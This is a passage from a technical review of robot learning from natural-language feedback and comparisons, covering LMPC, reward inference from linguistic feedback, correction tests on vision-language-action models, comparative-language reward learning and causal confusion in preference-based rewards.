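PaLM 2 stores these corrections only as text in the conversation, so they don't affect later sessions. Liang, Xia and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on 299 successful sessions and paraphrases of them. Given the first instruction, the model learned to predict the rest of the session: the code, the user's next complaint, the revised code, and so on until the user was satisfied. Including failed sessions in the training data made the results much worse.

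In a new session, the fine-tuned model generates eight possible continuations of the conversation. In one, the user might complain that the arm is too close to the pan, while in another they accept the first attempt. The software picks the continuation that reaches success in the fewest turns and runs only its next piece of code. It repeats the process after the user's real reply. Engineers call planning ahead and then replanning like this *model predictive control*, hence the method's name, Language Model Predictive Control (LMPC).

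The training data also included a label for each teacher, and the best quarter of teachers shared the label "top-user". In new sessions, the model always predicts what would happen with a top user. Leaving out the labels lowered success on unseen tasks by 10.5 percentage points in a test with two of the robots.

The researchers also trained a simpler version to predict only the final, successful code. The table gives results on tasks that were not in the training data.

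| Model | Sessions that succeeded | Succeeded on the first instruction | Succeeded after corrections | Average turns in successful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PaLM 2 | 39.4% | 17.5% | 21.9% | 2.4 |
| Trained to predict the final code | 59.4% | 41.7% | 17.8% | 1.6 |
| LMPC | 66.3% | 34.8% | 31.5% | 1.9 |

LMPC raised success by 26.9 percentage points, and most of that gain (17.3 points) came from sessions in which the first instruction was enough and users needed no correction. But the model also became better at using corrections. When the first attempt failed, users went on to succeed in 48% of sessions with LMPC, compared with 27% with the original model.

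The paper's summary calls the fall from 2.4 to 1.9 a fall in corrections, but the count includes the first instruction. Successful users therefore gave an average of 0.9 corrections instead of 1.4. On physical robots, success rose from 54% to 75%, but the average number of turns stayed at 2.9. These results compare language models with one another, so they don't show whether users would have taught the robots faster with comparisons.

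*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a more recent system, ARCHITECT, that can carry a correction over to later tasks without fine-tuning. Its language model writes robot programs that use existing tools for detecting objects, choosing grasps and planning movements. When corrected, the system writes a new program and updates a library of skills for future use.

### Inferring a reward instead of obeying

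Suppose a user tells a robot to "go left" because a pan is on the right. A robot that only follows the instruction will go left, and if it saves the instruction, it may keep going left after someone moves the pan. A robot that infers a reward treats the words as evidence about what the user wants. If it works out that the user wants it to avoid the pan, it can go right when the pan is on the left.

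*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2021) studied this kind of inference with an online game of ten rounds, each with a new layout. In each round, one player had 8 seconds to steer a robot to one corner and collect coloured shapes without knowing their values. A second player, the teacher, could see the values and then sent messages to the first.

The researchers' algorithm extracts two things from a message: a score ζ for how positive or negative it is, and a list f of the features it refers to. It then looks for weights w, one for each feature, that satisfy

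ζ ≈ f · w

In other words, the weights of the features in the message should add up to roughly its score.

| Message | What the teacher is doing | Features | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | Praising | Those of everything the learner collected | +17 |
| "Top left would have been better" | Giving a command after the fact | Those of the objects in that corner | +17 |
| "I think Yellow is bad" | Stating which features are bad | Yellow | −16 |

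Suppose the top left corner contained only pink squares, and the next round has pink squares at the bottom right. A robot that obeyed the second message would return to the top left, but the algorithm gives pink squares a higher weight, so its robot would go to the bottom right.

Praise is harder to learn from. If the learner has collected a pink square and a yellow circle, a score of +17 fits any two weights that add up to 17. With no other information, the algorithm divides the credit equally. If the teacher later says that yellow is bad, the algorithm gives more of the credit to the pink square.

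In games between 104 pairs of people, 63% of rounds contained praise or blame, 34% contained statements about features, and 6% contained commands. Teachers mostly described features at first and switched to praise as the learners improved. Sumers and colleagues suggest that commands were rare because it is easier to name a good colour than to describe the best route. Commands might be more common where actions are easier to describe, such as in a kitchen with one spoon and one pan.

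The researchers then had people teach three artificial learners, and all three learned from the messages. The best one also used assumptions about how people normally converse and came close to human performance. The human learners had an advantage because they could see their scores.

The method relies on a known set of features and a list of words for them. If the arm's noise annoys the user and noise isn't on the list, the algorithm may attribute the complaint to speed or the pan instead. Yang and colleagues avoid a fixed word list by learning numerical representations of phrases and trajectories. A robot should still obey some instructions, such as "stop", before it has inferred the reason for them.

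### Correcting vision-language-action models

Many recent general-purpose robot policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction and produce robot actions. A user might expect to correct a VLA like a chatbot, which can learn *in context*, meaning that it can use feedback from earlier in a conversation without retraining. Even chatbots do this imperfectly, and *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) explores ways to improve it.

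Torne and colleagues wrote in 2026 that VLAs cannot yet use language feedback in context the way language models can. *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time* (2025) describes in-context adaptation as difficult to achieve with VLAs, and uses a separate vision-language model to revise the robot's plan after each attempt. In *RICL* (2025), Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues report that VLAs trained by imitation don't naturally learn in context. They added this ability through fine-tuning, but their robots learn in context from demonstrations rather than words.

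*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers collected failed runs from five VLAs controlling a simulated arm. For each failure, an AI model wrote a one- or two-sentence correction, then a reversed version with, for example, "left" in place of "right". The researchers reran the task with the correction, with the reversed correction, and with no correction but a new random seed.

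| Models | Success on a plain retry | With the correction | With the reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs (390 failures) | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better (294 failures) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The retries had an advantage because the corrected runs kept the random seed that had led to failure. Comparing the correction with its reverse is fairer. None of the five models showed a statistically significant difference between the two, so the models made little use of the content of the corrections.

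Park and colleagues suspected the training data. A typical recording has a single instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", for all the reaching, gripping and lifting, so the models have little opportunity to learn how words should change a movement. After the researchers retrained them with a separate description for each part of a recording, the arm moved in the direction of the correction about 84% of the time. Without these descriptions, the figure was about 53%, close to chance. But success on the tasks did not improve consistently. In a harder test, an invisible barrier blocked one side of a carrot and the instruction named the open side, but every successful run still went over the barrier.

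These results come from short tasks in one simulator. The researchers also checked 50 corrections by hand and found that six did not match the failure.

VLAs respond better when someone names the next step. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 moments when two robot policies had stalled during long kitchen tasks in simulation. One policy was a VLA, and the other also predicted future video frames. Replacing the overall instruction with the correct next step, such as "Turn on the front right burner of the stove", made the robot 4.6 times as likely to complete that step. The rate rose from about 3% to 13%, so most attempts still failed. Naming the wrong step made success on the whole task less likely than keeping the overall instruction, which shows that the policies did use the content. The next-step instructions had the same format as those in the policies' training data,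 which may be why they worked better than free-form advice.

Tao and colleagues also used the coaching as training data, much as Shi and colleagues had. They had a vision-language model coach the video-predicting policy, kept the successful runs, and replaced the coach's sentences with the original task instruction. After fine-tuning on these runs, the policy succeeded without a coach in 59.3% of attempts, up from 47.4%. Fine-tuning on the same amount of human demonstration data raised success only to 49.4%. No person gave any of the coaching, so the experiment does not show how much of a user's time coaching would take.

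Another option is to bypass the VLA's language ability and translate the user's words into a movement. Kwon and colleagues use GPT-5 mini to turn one sentence into a direction, a size and a time window. For example, "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" becomes a downward push, which the software adds to the VLA's own movement during that second.

They tested this on a physical arm after moving its base, which made it miss objects.

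| Task, 30 trials each | Without corrections | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, familiar object, in each of two conditions | 10 | 30 |
| Pick and place, new object | 2 | 24 |
| Fold a shirt or stack boxes | 0 | 0 |

Each correction took 40 to 80 seconds to write and was used for ten trials. The method can fix a movement that is too short or too weak, but this was the problem in under a quarter of the instructions the models failed. It can't help a robot that has selected the wrong bowl or hasn't learned to fold a shirt.

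In simulation, the corrections turned 65 of 139 failed runs on familiar tasks into successes. Kwon and colleagues did not test plain retries, which might also have fixed some of these runs. Applying a correction to every run can make successful runs fail. On a microwave task, it fixed 5 of 9 failed runs but caused 8 of 41 successful ones to fail. The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, and the robot did not learn from them.

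The exact wording of an instruction matters too. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) describes a method that searches for instructions that make an unchanged VLA more successful. It starts from an AI model's descriptions of what the robot is doing and tries variations of them.

Torne and colleagues' statement therefore holds for free-form advice on how to move, at least in the models Park and colleagues tested. It would be too strong as a claim about all language, because a well-timed instruction in a familiar format can help.

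General-purpose models may offer a way around the problem. *RoboICL* (2026) presents a method for controlling robots through in-context learning with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that was not built for robotics. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), which evaluates the same model, notes that such models can issue robot actions directly but are more reliable on some tasks than others. According to Kwon and colleagues, Astra can misjudge the height of a lift, the angle of approach or the timing of a correction even when it seems to understand the task. A robot could therefore understand "slower near the pan" and still move at the wrong speed.

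## Learning a reward from comparative phrases

In Yang and colleagues' method, when a user says "move farther from the pan", the software turns the phrase into preferences between trajectories and fits a reward function to them, much as if the user had chosen between pairs of trajectories. The robot does not have to act on the phrase itself. The software first has to learn what difference between two trajectories each phrase describes.

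### A shared space for runs and phrases

The software represents every trajectory and every phrase as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, in the same space. One neural network converts each step of a trajectory into an embedding. *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback* (Tien, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper, describes an early version of the method in which the embedding of a whole trajectory is the average of the embeddings of its steps. A second network, the existing language model T5, converts the phrases. Training a language model from scratch would have taken far more examples than the researchers could collect.

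Each training example consists of two runs, A and B, and a phrase that describes how B differs from A, whether or not the difference is desirable. If B is faster, the phrase may be "move faster". The phrases for one simulated task include "Lift the cube worse."

Training adjusts both networks until the phrase's vector ψ points in the same direction as the difference between the two runs' vectors, φ_B − φ_A. The *alignment loss* measures how far they are from this:

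alignment loss = ln(1 + exp(−ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)))

In a simplified example, each embedding has only two numbers, one for speed and one for distance from the pan. Real embeddings are longer, and a single number need not stand for a single quality. Run A is at (0.6, 0.2) and run B is at (0.5, 0.7), so the difference from A to B is (−0.1, 0.5). If "move farther from the pan" has the vector (0, 1), its dot product with the difference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. "Move faster", at (1, 0), has a dot product of −0.1 and a loss of 0.74, so it describes this pair less well.

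A second term in the loss keeps run vectors no longer than 1 and phrase vectors close to length 1. Without it, training could lower the alignment loss just by making every vector longer. But it also gives "slightly farther" and "much farther" vectors of about the same length, so the method learns the direction of a change much better than its size.

The researchers tested the embeddings on two simulated tasks. In Robosuite, an arm picks up a cube near a bottle, and in Meta-World, an arm presses a button at the side of a table. To get varied runs, they trained policies on rewards with random weights, producing 448 runs for the first task and 324 for the second. They wrote phrases for a few features, such as the arm's height and speed, and GPT-3.5 expanded these to 629 and 660 sentences. A program then compared the features of each pair of runs and attached a matching sentence.

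They used runs and sentences held back from training to measure how often the phrase's vector was correct, meaning that its product with the difference was positive. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

| Training | Robosuite | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory network only, language model unchanged | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Trajectory network first, then both together | 84.9% | 82.9% |

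The better version still misinterprets about one phrase in six. Some of these errors may involve runs that barely differ, where a mistake does little harm. A larger language model might not help much, since Tien and colleagues tried three sizes of BERT, an older model, and the scores differed by only 0.01.

### Several preferences from one phrase

Once runs and phrases share a space, the software can add a phrase to a run. Suppose a user watches a run at (0.6, 0.2), which is fast but close to the pan, and says "move farther from the pan". Adding the phrase's vector, (0, 1), gives (0.6, 1.2). This point represents an imagined run that is just as fast but farther from the pan. It exists only as numbers, and the robot may be unable to perform it.

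The phrase now gives an *explicit preference*, because the user would presumably choose the imagined run over the one shown. The software puts this preference into the Bradley–Terry formula as though the user had made the choice.

Yang and colleagues also use the phrases the user did not say. The software samples other phrases from its list, estimates the run each would have produced, and records an *implicit preference* for the run the user asked for over each of the estimated runs.

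An example with two candidate reward functions shows what the implicit preferences add. The first gives 1 point per unit of speed and 2 per unit of distance, and the second gives 2 per unit of speed and 1 per unit of distance.

| Run | Vector | Return if distance counts double | Return if speed counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to the user | (0.6, 0.2) | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| "Farther from the pan" (the user's phrase) | (0.6, 1.2) | 3.0 | 2.4 |
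| "Faster" | (1.6, 0.2) | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| "Slower" | (−0.4, 0.2) | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| "Closer to the pan" | (0.6, −0.8) | −1.0 | 0.4 |

The explicit preference hardly separates the two. The first reward function gives it a probability of 88% and the second 73%, so both fit. But the first gives a 73% probability to preferring "farther" over "faster", and the second gives only 27%. The full loss combines both kinds of preference:

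loss = −ln P(imagined run over shown run) − average of ln P(imagined run over each alternative)

With the three alternatives in the table, the result is 0.25 for the first reward function and 0.81 for the second. The explicit preference alone would have given 0.13 and 0.31. Training therefore moves more strongly towards a reward that prioritises distance.

This works only if the user named the change they cared about most. Tien and colleagues had written that they still needed a model of how people choose which feature to comment on. The implicit preferences provide one, but it is based on a plausible assumption, not on observations of what people mention. Hirota and colleagues later added an adjustable weight to the implicit part, so a designer who doubts the assumption can lower that weight.

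The reward functions in the table are also simpler than the real ones because they are weighted sums. The imagined run differs from the displayed run only by the phrase's vector, so with a weighted sum, the difference in their rewards is the same whichever run was displayed. If a user says "faster" after a slow run and "slower" after a fast one, the two requests cancel and the robot learns nothing about speed. Yang and colleagues use a neural network as the reward function, which can give its highest score to a moderate speed.

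### Improving one run or learning for the next

The shared space also allows a simpler use of phrases, without a reward function. In *trajectory improvement*, the software searches a fixed set of runs for the one that best matches the requested change, shows it to the user, and waits for another phrase. Each candidate φ′ gets the score

score = ψ · (φ′ − φ) / (length of φ′ × length of φ)

where φ is the run the user has just seen. Yang and colleagues tried this with simulated users over 15 rounds and repeated the test 100 times. The runs improved on both tasks but stayed worse, on average, than the best run in the set. The software forgets each phrase as soon as it has acted on it, so it can go back and forth between the same runs.

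A set of three runs is enough to cause this. The user here values speed and distance equally, at 1 point per unit.

| Run | Vector | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, close to the pan | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.80 |
| Medium speed, far from the pan | (0, 0.95) | 0.95 |
| Fairly fast, fairly far | (0.5, 0.7) | 1.20 |

The user sees the first run and says "farther". The second run scores 1.25 and the third 0.92, so the software shows the second. The user then says "faster". Now the first run scores 1.00 and the third 0.61, so the software shows the first run again. It never shows the third run, the user's favourite, because a more extreme run scores higher on each request.

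Reward learning avoids the loop because it fits one reward function to all the phrases at once. "Farther" and "faster" would each raise the weight on the feature they describe, and with equal weights the third run has the highest return. The robot can also reuse the reward function to rank runs the user has never seen.

In the workshop version, Tien and colleagues had expected that improving one quality might worsen another and temporarily lower the reward, but the average reward kept rising. They suspected that this was because they searched only a small set of 22 runs.

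Searching a fixed set of runs also means the result can be no better than the best run in the set, whatever the user says. Yang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning or a planner could create new runs instead, though this would take more computation.

### Choosing which run to show

The robot can influence what a user comments on only through the run it shows. The first version of the method picked runs at random. Yang and colleagues named better selection as future work, and Hirota and colleagues published a method for it in November 2025.

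They choose the run whose phrase should give the most information gain, the same measure as for comparisons. This takes a formula for how likely each phrase is:

P(phrase) = ψ · (φ* − φ) / (sum of the same product over all the phrases)

Here φ is the run shown to the user and φ* is the user's favourite. A phrase is likely if it points from the run shown towards the favourite. The formula works only for phrases that would improve the run, because it would give the others negative probabilities.

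The robot does not know the favourite, of course. Hirota and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum and that the weights and the run vectors all have a length of about 1. The favourite run then has the same vector as the weights, so guessing the weights is enough. The selection goes as follows:

1. From the phrases so far, the software estimates a bell-shaped distribution over the reward weights.
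2. It draws many possible sets of weights from this distribution, each standing for one possible user, and draws phrases those users might say.
3. For each run it could show, it calculates how much the phrase would reveal about which user it is dealing with.
4. It shows the run with the highest result.

Suppose there are two equally likely users. One cares only about distance and has a favourite at (0, 1), and the other cares only about speed and has a favourite at (1, 0). They can say "farther from the pan" or "faster".

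| Run shown | Vector | Distance user says "farther" | Speed user says "farther" | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and close to the pan | (−0.6, −0.8) | 75% | 33% | 0.13 bits |
| Medium speed, right over the pan | (0, −1) | 100% | 50% | 0.31 bits |

The slow run has two faults, and either user might complain about either fault. After the second run, only the user who prioritizes speed would ask for more speed, so the robot learns more from the answer.

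Hirota and colleagues use the weighted sum only to choose runs. To get the final reward function, they train a neural network on the collected phrases. They acknowledge that a real user's reward may be more complicated than their selection method assumes, for example if the user would be happy with either of two quite different routes.

### Results with simulated users

In the simulations, a program acted as the user. It had a hidden weight for each feature and access to the best run under those weights. For the run being shown, it multiplied each feature's weight by the difference in that feature between this run and the best one. The larger the product, the more likely the program was to mention that feature. It then picked a random sentence about the feature from the same collection that GPT-3.5 had expanded.

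For the comparison method, the program chose between two randomly picked runs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so some of its choices were also wrong. Yang and colleagues used three simulated users per task, each with three random seeds. On both tasks, the reward function learned from phrases needed fewer queries to predict the user's choices well than the one learned from comparisons. The run it scored highest also reached a high true reward sooner, most clearly in Meta-World. When explicit and implicit preferences were tested separately, each did worse than the two together.

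Hirota and colleagues repeated the test with five simulated users in Robosuite and three in Meta-World, and phrases beat comparisons again. Selecting the runs actively improved the results further. They also tried three other ways to combine phrases with active selection:

| Method | How it picks the run to show | Final reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Their method | Information gain, from sampled weights | A neural network |
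| Purely Bayesian | Information gain, from sampled weights | The average of the sampled weights |
| BALD | Information gain, from several neural networks | The networks' average |
| Query by committee | The run on whose reward several networks disagree most | The networks' average |

The four methods performed similarly. Hirota and colleagues' method predicted choices best on both tasks, but in Robosuite it found good runs no faster than its rivals. The purely Bayesian version was unstable from query to query because it draws new weights each time. They suspect that the versions with several networks did worse because the networks were too similar to disagree usefully. Only one rival, query by committee, doesn't use information gain, so the experiment is better evidence about how to calculate information gain than about whether to use it.

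The simulated users make the task easier for phrases in two ways. They talk only about features that the training sentences covered, in sentences from the same collection, whereas a real person might also complain about something else, such as the noise of the motor. They also tend to mention the change that would help most, which is the assumption behind the implicit preferences. The ablation therefore shows that the implicit part works if people choose their phrases this way, but it doesn't test whether they do.

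Yang and colleagues stress that the learning algorithm never receives the features or the weights, and that the features serve only to create the data. This answers the worry that the solution leaked into the method, but the teacher and learner still had the same vocabulary.

### Tests with people and a real arm

For their next experiment, with the spoon and the pan, Yang and colleagues collected 321 trajectories of the arm before any volunteer arrived. The trajectories varied in speed, in distance from the pan and in how well the arm picked up the spoon. The researchers matched them with 496 sentences to train the embeddings, and kept a separate set of 32 trajectories for the volunteers.

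Ten people first tried trajectory improvement. They saw a poor run and gave up to ten phrases, stopping when they were satisfied. Most liked the experience, but the number of phrases they needed clustered around two values. Hirota and colleagues suggest that the 32 runs may not have included what some people wanted. They add that some people may have been stricter than others, or started with high expectations and relaxed them.

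The same ten people then compared the two ways of teaching a reward. Each answered 20 queries with phrases and 20 with choices, all about randomly picked runs. Five people started with phrases and the other five with choices. After every five queries, the robot showed the run that the learned reward ranked highest, and the person rated it from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Survey scores, averaged over all questions | 23.9% higher for phrases |
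| Time per query, including typing | 11.3% less for phrases |
| Area under the curve of the ratings | Higher for phrases, p < 0.05 |
| Found the method time-efficient | Phrases 9 of 10, comparisons 1 of 10 |
| Found it adaptable | Phrases 8 of 10, comparisons 3 of 10 |
| Found it convenient | Phrases 6 of 10, comparisons 8 of 10 |

The 23.9% measures people's opinions about the teaching, such as how fast the robot seemed to adapt and how far they trusted it, not how well the arm took the spoon. People also knew which method they were using, since they typed for one and clicked for the other, so anyone who finds talking to a robot more appealing could have scored the typed method higher for that reason.

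Giving a comparative phrase takes somewhat less time than choosing between two runs. The person watches one run instead of two, which should nearly halve the viewing time, but typing the phrase uses up most of that saving. Hirota and colleagues expect that speaking would save more time, because several people typed long sentences. The time per phrase also varied more than the time per choice.

Bıyık, the senior researcher on both papers, says of this method that robots learn almost twice as fast from language. The measured 11.3% reduction in time per query is too small to explain that by itself. To halve the total time, the robot would also need about 44% fewer phrases than choices. Phrases may well reduce the number of queries that much, but neither paper reports a figure for people.

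Comparisons did better on convenience. They need only a click, and the researchers accept that a two-way choice may be easier to give. This result may depend on the user. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, calls language a low-burden alternative to exhaustive pairwise comparisons. A fixed questionnaire was also low-burden in that study, but someone has to write a new one each time the robot gains an ability. The paper does not claim that language led to better robot behaviour.

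The ten volunteers were not typical household users either. Hirota and colleagues report that the volunteers were about 24 years old on average and rated their experience with machine learning at an average of 4.1 out of 5. People who know how such systems work may give more usable phrases than people who don't.

The participants had also practised giving phrases, but not comparisons, because everyone had spent the first study giving phrases to the same arm about the same spoon. Having half of them start with comparisons in the second study balanced the order within that study but couldn't undo the earlier practice, which could have made them quicker and more at ease with phrases. Hirota and colleagues say that this may have introduced some bias, and that they did not show participants the results of the first study until the second was over.

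### The dip in the ratings

The average rating for phrases fell between the fifth and the tenth query, although the robot had twice as much feedback by then. Yang and colleagues offer two explanations. The average after five queries may have been too high by chance, because there were only ten people and their ratings varied widely. Or people may have been more lenient at that point because they had watched the robot only five times, compared with ten times for the comparison method.

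If leniency explains this dip, it could affect the other ratings too, because at every rating people who gave phrases had watched half as many runs as people who made choices. If people lose patience as they watch more runs, the ratings are biased towards phrases throughout, even where the two rewards are equally good. Watching less is more pleasant for users, which is a real advantage of phrases, but it is not evidence that the robot learned more.

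Researchers can avoid the problem by giving participants a known goal. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gave every task a preset preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and participants typed corrections to make the robot match it. The researchers could then score the learned reward directly, without asking how satisfied anyone was. Their method had learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence of tasks. The study covered corrections and demonstrations, so it didn't test how well comparisons would work. A drawback of preset preferences is that people may explain a goal they were given differently from one of their own.

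Yang and colleagues told their volunteers to aim for a run that picked up the spoon and avoided the pan, but let them choose the speed. A score for the first two qualities was therefore possible in principle, in addition to the ratings.

### What the robot learned beforehand

The 20 phrases from each person were a small part of what the robot learned from. The researchers also trained the embeddings on 192 of the 321 trajectories. These 192 can form 18,336 different pairs, which a program could label because the researchers had defined speed, distance and success as measurable features. The count of 20 queries does not include any of this training data.

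Leaving it out is reasonable if many users share the same embeddings. A manufacturer could train them once and ship them with every arm, and each buyer would then need only a few phrases. But Yang and colleagues state that their model is limited to feedback about objects in the training data. If that data includes a pan but a buyer's kitchen has a kettle, someone may have to collect more runs first. A robot that learns from comparisons needs no training in the meaning of words, though it too could benefit from a network that already summarises runs well.

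The instructions also gave people a strong hint about what feedback would work. Their examples were "move faster", "avoid the pan better" and "be more adept at picking up the spoon", which correspond to the three features in the training data. People could still type what they liked.

Ordinary speech is less precise than this. Hirota and colleagues give the example "Be careful around that stove", which is not a comparison and could concern speed, distance or both. Hwang and colleagues see such vagueness as a reason to combine language with another kind of feedback. Hirota and colleagues instead suggest using a large language model to identify which features a vague sentence refers to, or to split a sentence about several features into single requests. They also suggest mixing automatically labelled pairs with descriptions by people, to reduce the work of preparing the data. They had not yet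 tested these ideas.

Their third study tested active selection on the same task with ten new people. Each person gave 20 phrases about random runs and 20 about selected ones. Survey scores were 8.31% higher with active selection, which the project's website, *Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, presents as a better user experience. Ratings of the robot's best runs were also higher, but the difference in the area under the curve could easily be due to chance (p < 0.33).

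Hirota and colleagues say active selection helped less here than in their simulations because there were few runs. With 20 queries and only 32 runs, random selection shows most of the runs that active selection would have chosen. The simulations used 50 queries and hundreds of runs.

The same small set makes the test of phrases against choices less demanding than it sounds. The arm did not learn a new movement in any of these studies. The learned reward was only used to pick a favourite from 32 finished runs. If each run is equally likely to be the favourite, identifying it takes 5 bits, which five ideal comparisons could provide, although the 20 comparisons in the study were far from ideal.

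### The missing rival

The comparison method used random pairs in all of these experiments. That made it a fair baseline for the first version of the phrase method, which also showed random runs. It was no longer fair once Hirota and colleagues added active selection to the phrase method but not to the comparison method. Of the six methods in their simulations, only one uses comparisons, and it still picks its pairs at random.

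Bıyık credits choosing comparisons by information gain with a tenfold improvement in data efficiency over earlier selection methods, which already beat random selection on some tasks. Neither paper gives a ratio for how much faster learning is from phrases than from comparisons, so it is hard to say whether well-chosen comparisons would close the gap.

Active selection might also reduce the time per choice. Hirota and colleagues explain that comparisons took longer partly because people had to think hard about pairs of nearly equal runs. Choosing pairs by information gain avoids such pairs, so choosing them at random may have reduced the information the comparison method gathered and accounted for some of the 11.3%.

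A stronger comparison-based method could also use the three features that the researchers had already defined as important to the task. If the robot received these features directly and the reward were a weighted sum of them, comparisons would only have to determine two ratios between the weights. With 100 possible values for each ratio, that takes about 13 bits, or at least 14 correct answers, and each person gave 20. People make mistakes, so the real number needed would be higher, perhaps several times higher.

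Such a robot could not understand a phrase about a feature that it can recognise but that nobody has asked about, and the phrase method should have its greatest advantage with these phrases. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Hirota and colleagues measured that advantage by giving both methods the same features, the same freedom to choose questions and the same amount of a person's time.

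## Comparisons with reasons and comparisons on named qualities

A user can also combine a choice with words, either by picking one of two runs and saying why, or by comparing the runs separately on qualities such as speed and care. Researchers turned to this mixed feedback largely because a choice alone often has more than one possible explanation, and the robot may learn the wrong one.

### Learning the wrong cause

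The user in the earlier example wanted a large box for toys but saw only large red boxes beside small blue ones. A reward function based on redness is an example of *causal confusion*, in which a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the one that matters. More questions about the same boxes would not help, because all the large ones are red and all the small ones are blue.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates the problem to a known failure in the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right during training, so an agent can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin.

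Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that causal confusion can ruin a policy even when data are plentiful. For each of their three simulated arm tasks, a program that knew the true reward supplied 52,326 comparisons.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
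|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, fast movement had coincided with high reward slightly more often than not, and the arm learned to spin. In the feeding task, nearly every recorded run approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward used the signed distance to the mouth, which is positive in front of the face and negative behind it. Lower values were better in the recordings, so the arm received the most reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

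High accuracy did not reveal these faults because the test pairs contained the same coincidences as the training pairs. In one experiment, a reward function with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*, where the learned reward predicts comparisons well but a robot that optimises it behaves badly.

Deleting irrelevant features, such as joint speeds, greatly improved results on the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the distance to the mouth, a feature the robot needs.

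A stated reason could rule out some of these explanations. If the reason is "because the spoon got closer to the mouth", the robot can rule out joint speed. But if the spoon always comes from the front, that reason fits both signed and unsigned distance, so a reason narrows the possibilities only as far as the robot can tell what the words refer to.

### Asking which feature mattered

The simplest approach is to give the user a list. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, taught a simulated car a driving style using seven features, such as speed and distance from other cars. After each comparison, the user also said which feature was most responsible for their choice. The algorithm assumes that

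P(user names feature f) ∝ exp(β × weight of f × difference between the two runs in f)

Suppose one run of the arm is 3 seconds quicker than another and spends 1 second less above the pan. A user who loses 1 point per second and 5 per second above the pan gains 3 points from the first difference and 5 from the second. With β = 1, this user names the pan as the reason 88% of the time. A user with the opposite weights gains 15 points from the time saved and 1 from the pan, and almost always names time. Both users choose the same run, so the choice alone is not enough to tell them apart.

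If the quicker run had spent *more* time above the pan, the choice would have shown which concern was stronger, and the reason would have added little. Reasons are therefore most useful when several qualities favour the same run, which is also when causal confusion arises. With seven features, naming one adds at most 2.8 bits to the one bit from the choice.

Ten students with driving experience answered 20 queries with an extra question about features and 20 without it. In new traffic scenes, they preferred the car trained with the extra question 74% of the time. The queries with the extra question asked for two answers each, so they also took the students more work. Students could skip the feature question if they were unsure, because simulations had shown that skipping was better than guessing.

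A fixed list is awkward for users who would rather speak freely. In Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, the list stays inside the software:

1. The user picks one of two clips and can type a reason.
2. GPT-4 matches the reason to features on the list. It also decides whether the user liked the robot's behaviour on each feature, and whether the feature's value was high or low.
3. A program finds the part of the preferred clip where that value was highest or lowest.
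4. Training raises the reward there if the user approved and lowers it if they complained, in addition to fitting the choice itself.

A written reason also shows the robot when something good or bad happened, which a choice between whole clips does not. If the user writes that the arm came too near the pan, the penalty applies to the moment when the arm was nearest.

In two simulated tasks, this method learned faster from 200 queries than plain comparisons did from 400. A program supplied the features directly, so nobody had to write or interpret a sentence. Holk and colleagues then recruited 40 online participants to teach a simulated robot to move among people. Half gave only choices and half could add reasons, and each group supplied 400 answers. The robot trained with reasons reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained on choices alone.

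Participants gave a reason for 61% of their preferences. GPT-4 identified the same features as a human labeller in about 86% of cases, but about 12% of the time it produced a feature the participant had not mentioned. Holk and colleagues note that many of its errors still fitted the robot's general goal. Such errors are less harmful for an ordinary task, but more of a problem for a user with unusual tastes.

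*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also uses the features people don't mention when they explain a preference. If a user prefers a large red box to a small blue one "because of its size", the algorithm treats colour as irrelevant and swaps the boxes' colours. This creates a training example that was missing from the data, in which the user prefers a large blue box to a small red one.

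The method also asks for a separate preference on each feature. In a study of 36 people, 12 for each type of question, participants judged pictures of mushrooms using scoring rules they were given. Combining reasons with feature preferences produced more accurate rewards than plain comparisons did, most clearly when only a few features mattered. It did not take people significantly longer, but with only 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

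Swapping features is easy when software stores a box as a list of properties, but much harder in a video, where changing the arm's speed changes everything that follows. The method also assumes that people mention everything that matters. If a user prefers a run that stays farther from the pan and is much faster, but mentions only the pan, the swapped example may record a preference they do not have.

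### Splitting a run along the stated reason

*ReCouPLe*, a March 2026 method by Hwang and colleagues, does not use a list of features. The user gives a reason in an ordinary sentence. A language model whose weights stay fixed during training converts the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A trainable network converts the run into a vector φ, and the reward is the dot product φ · θ.

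The method then splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:
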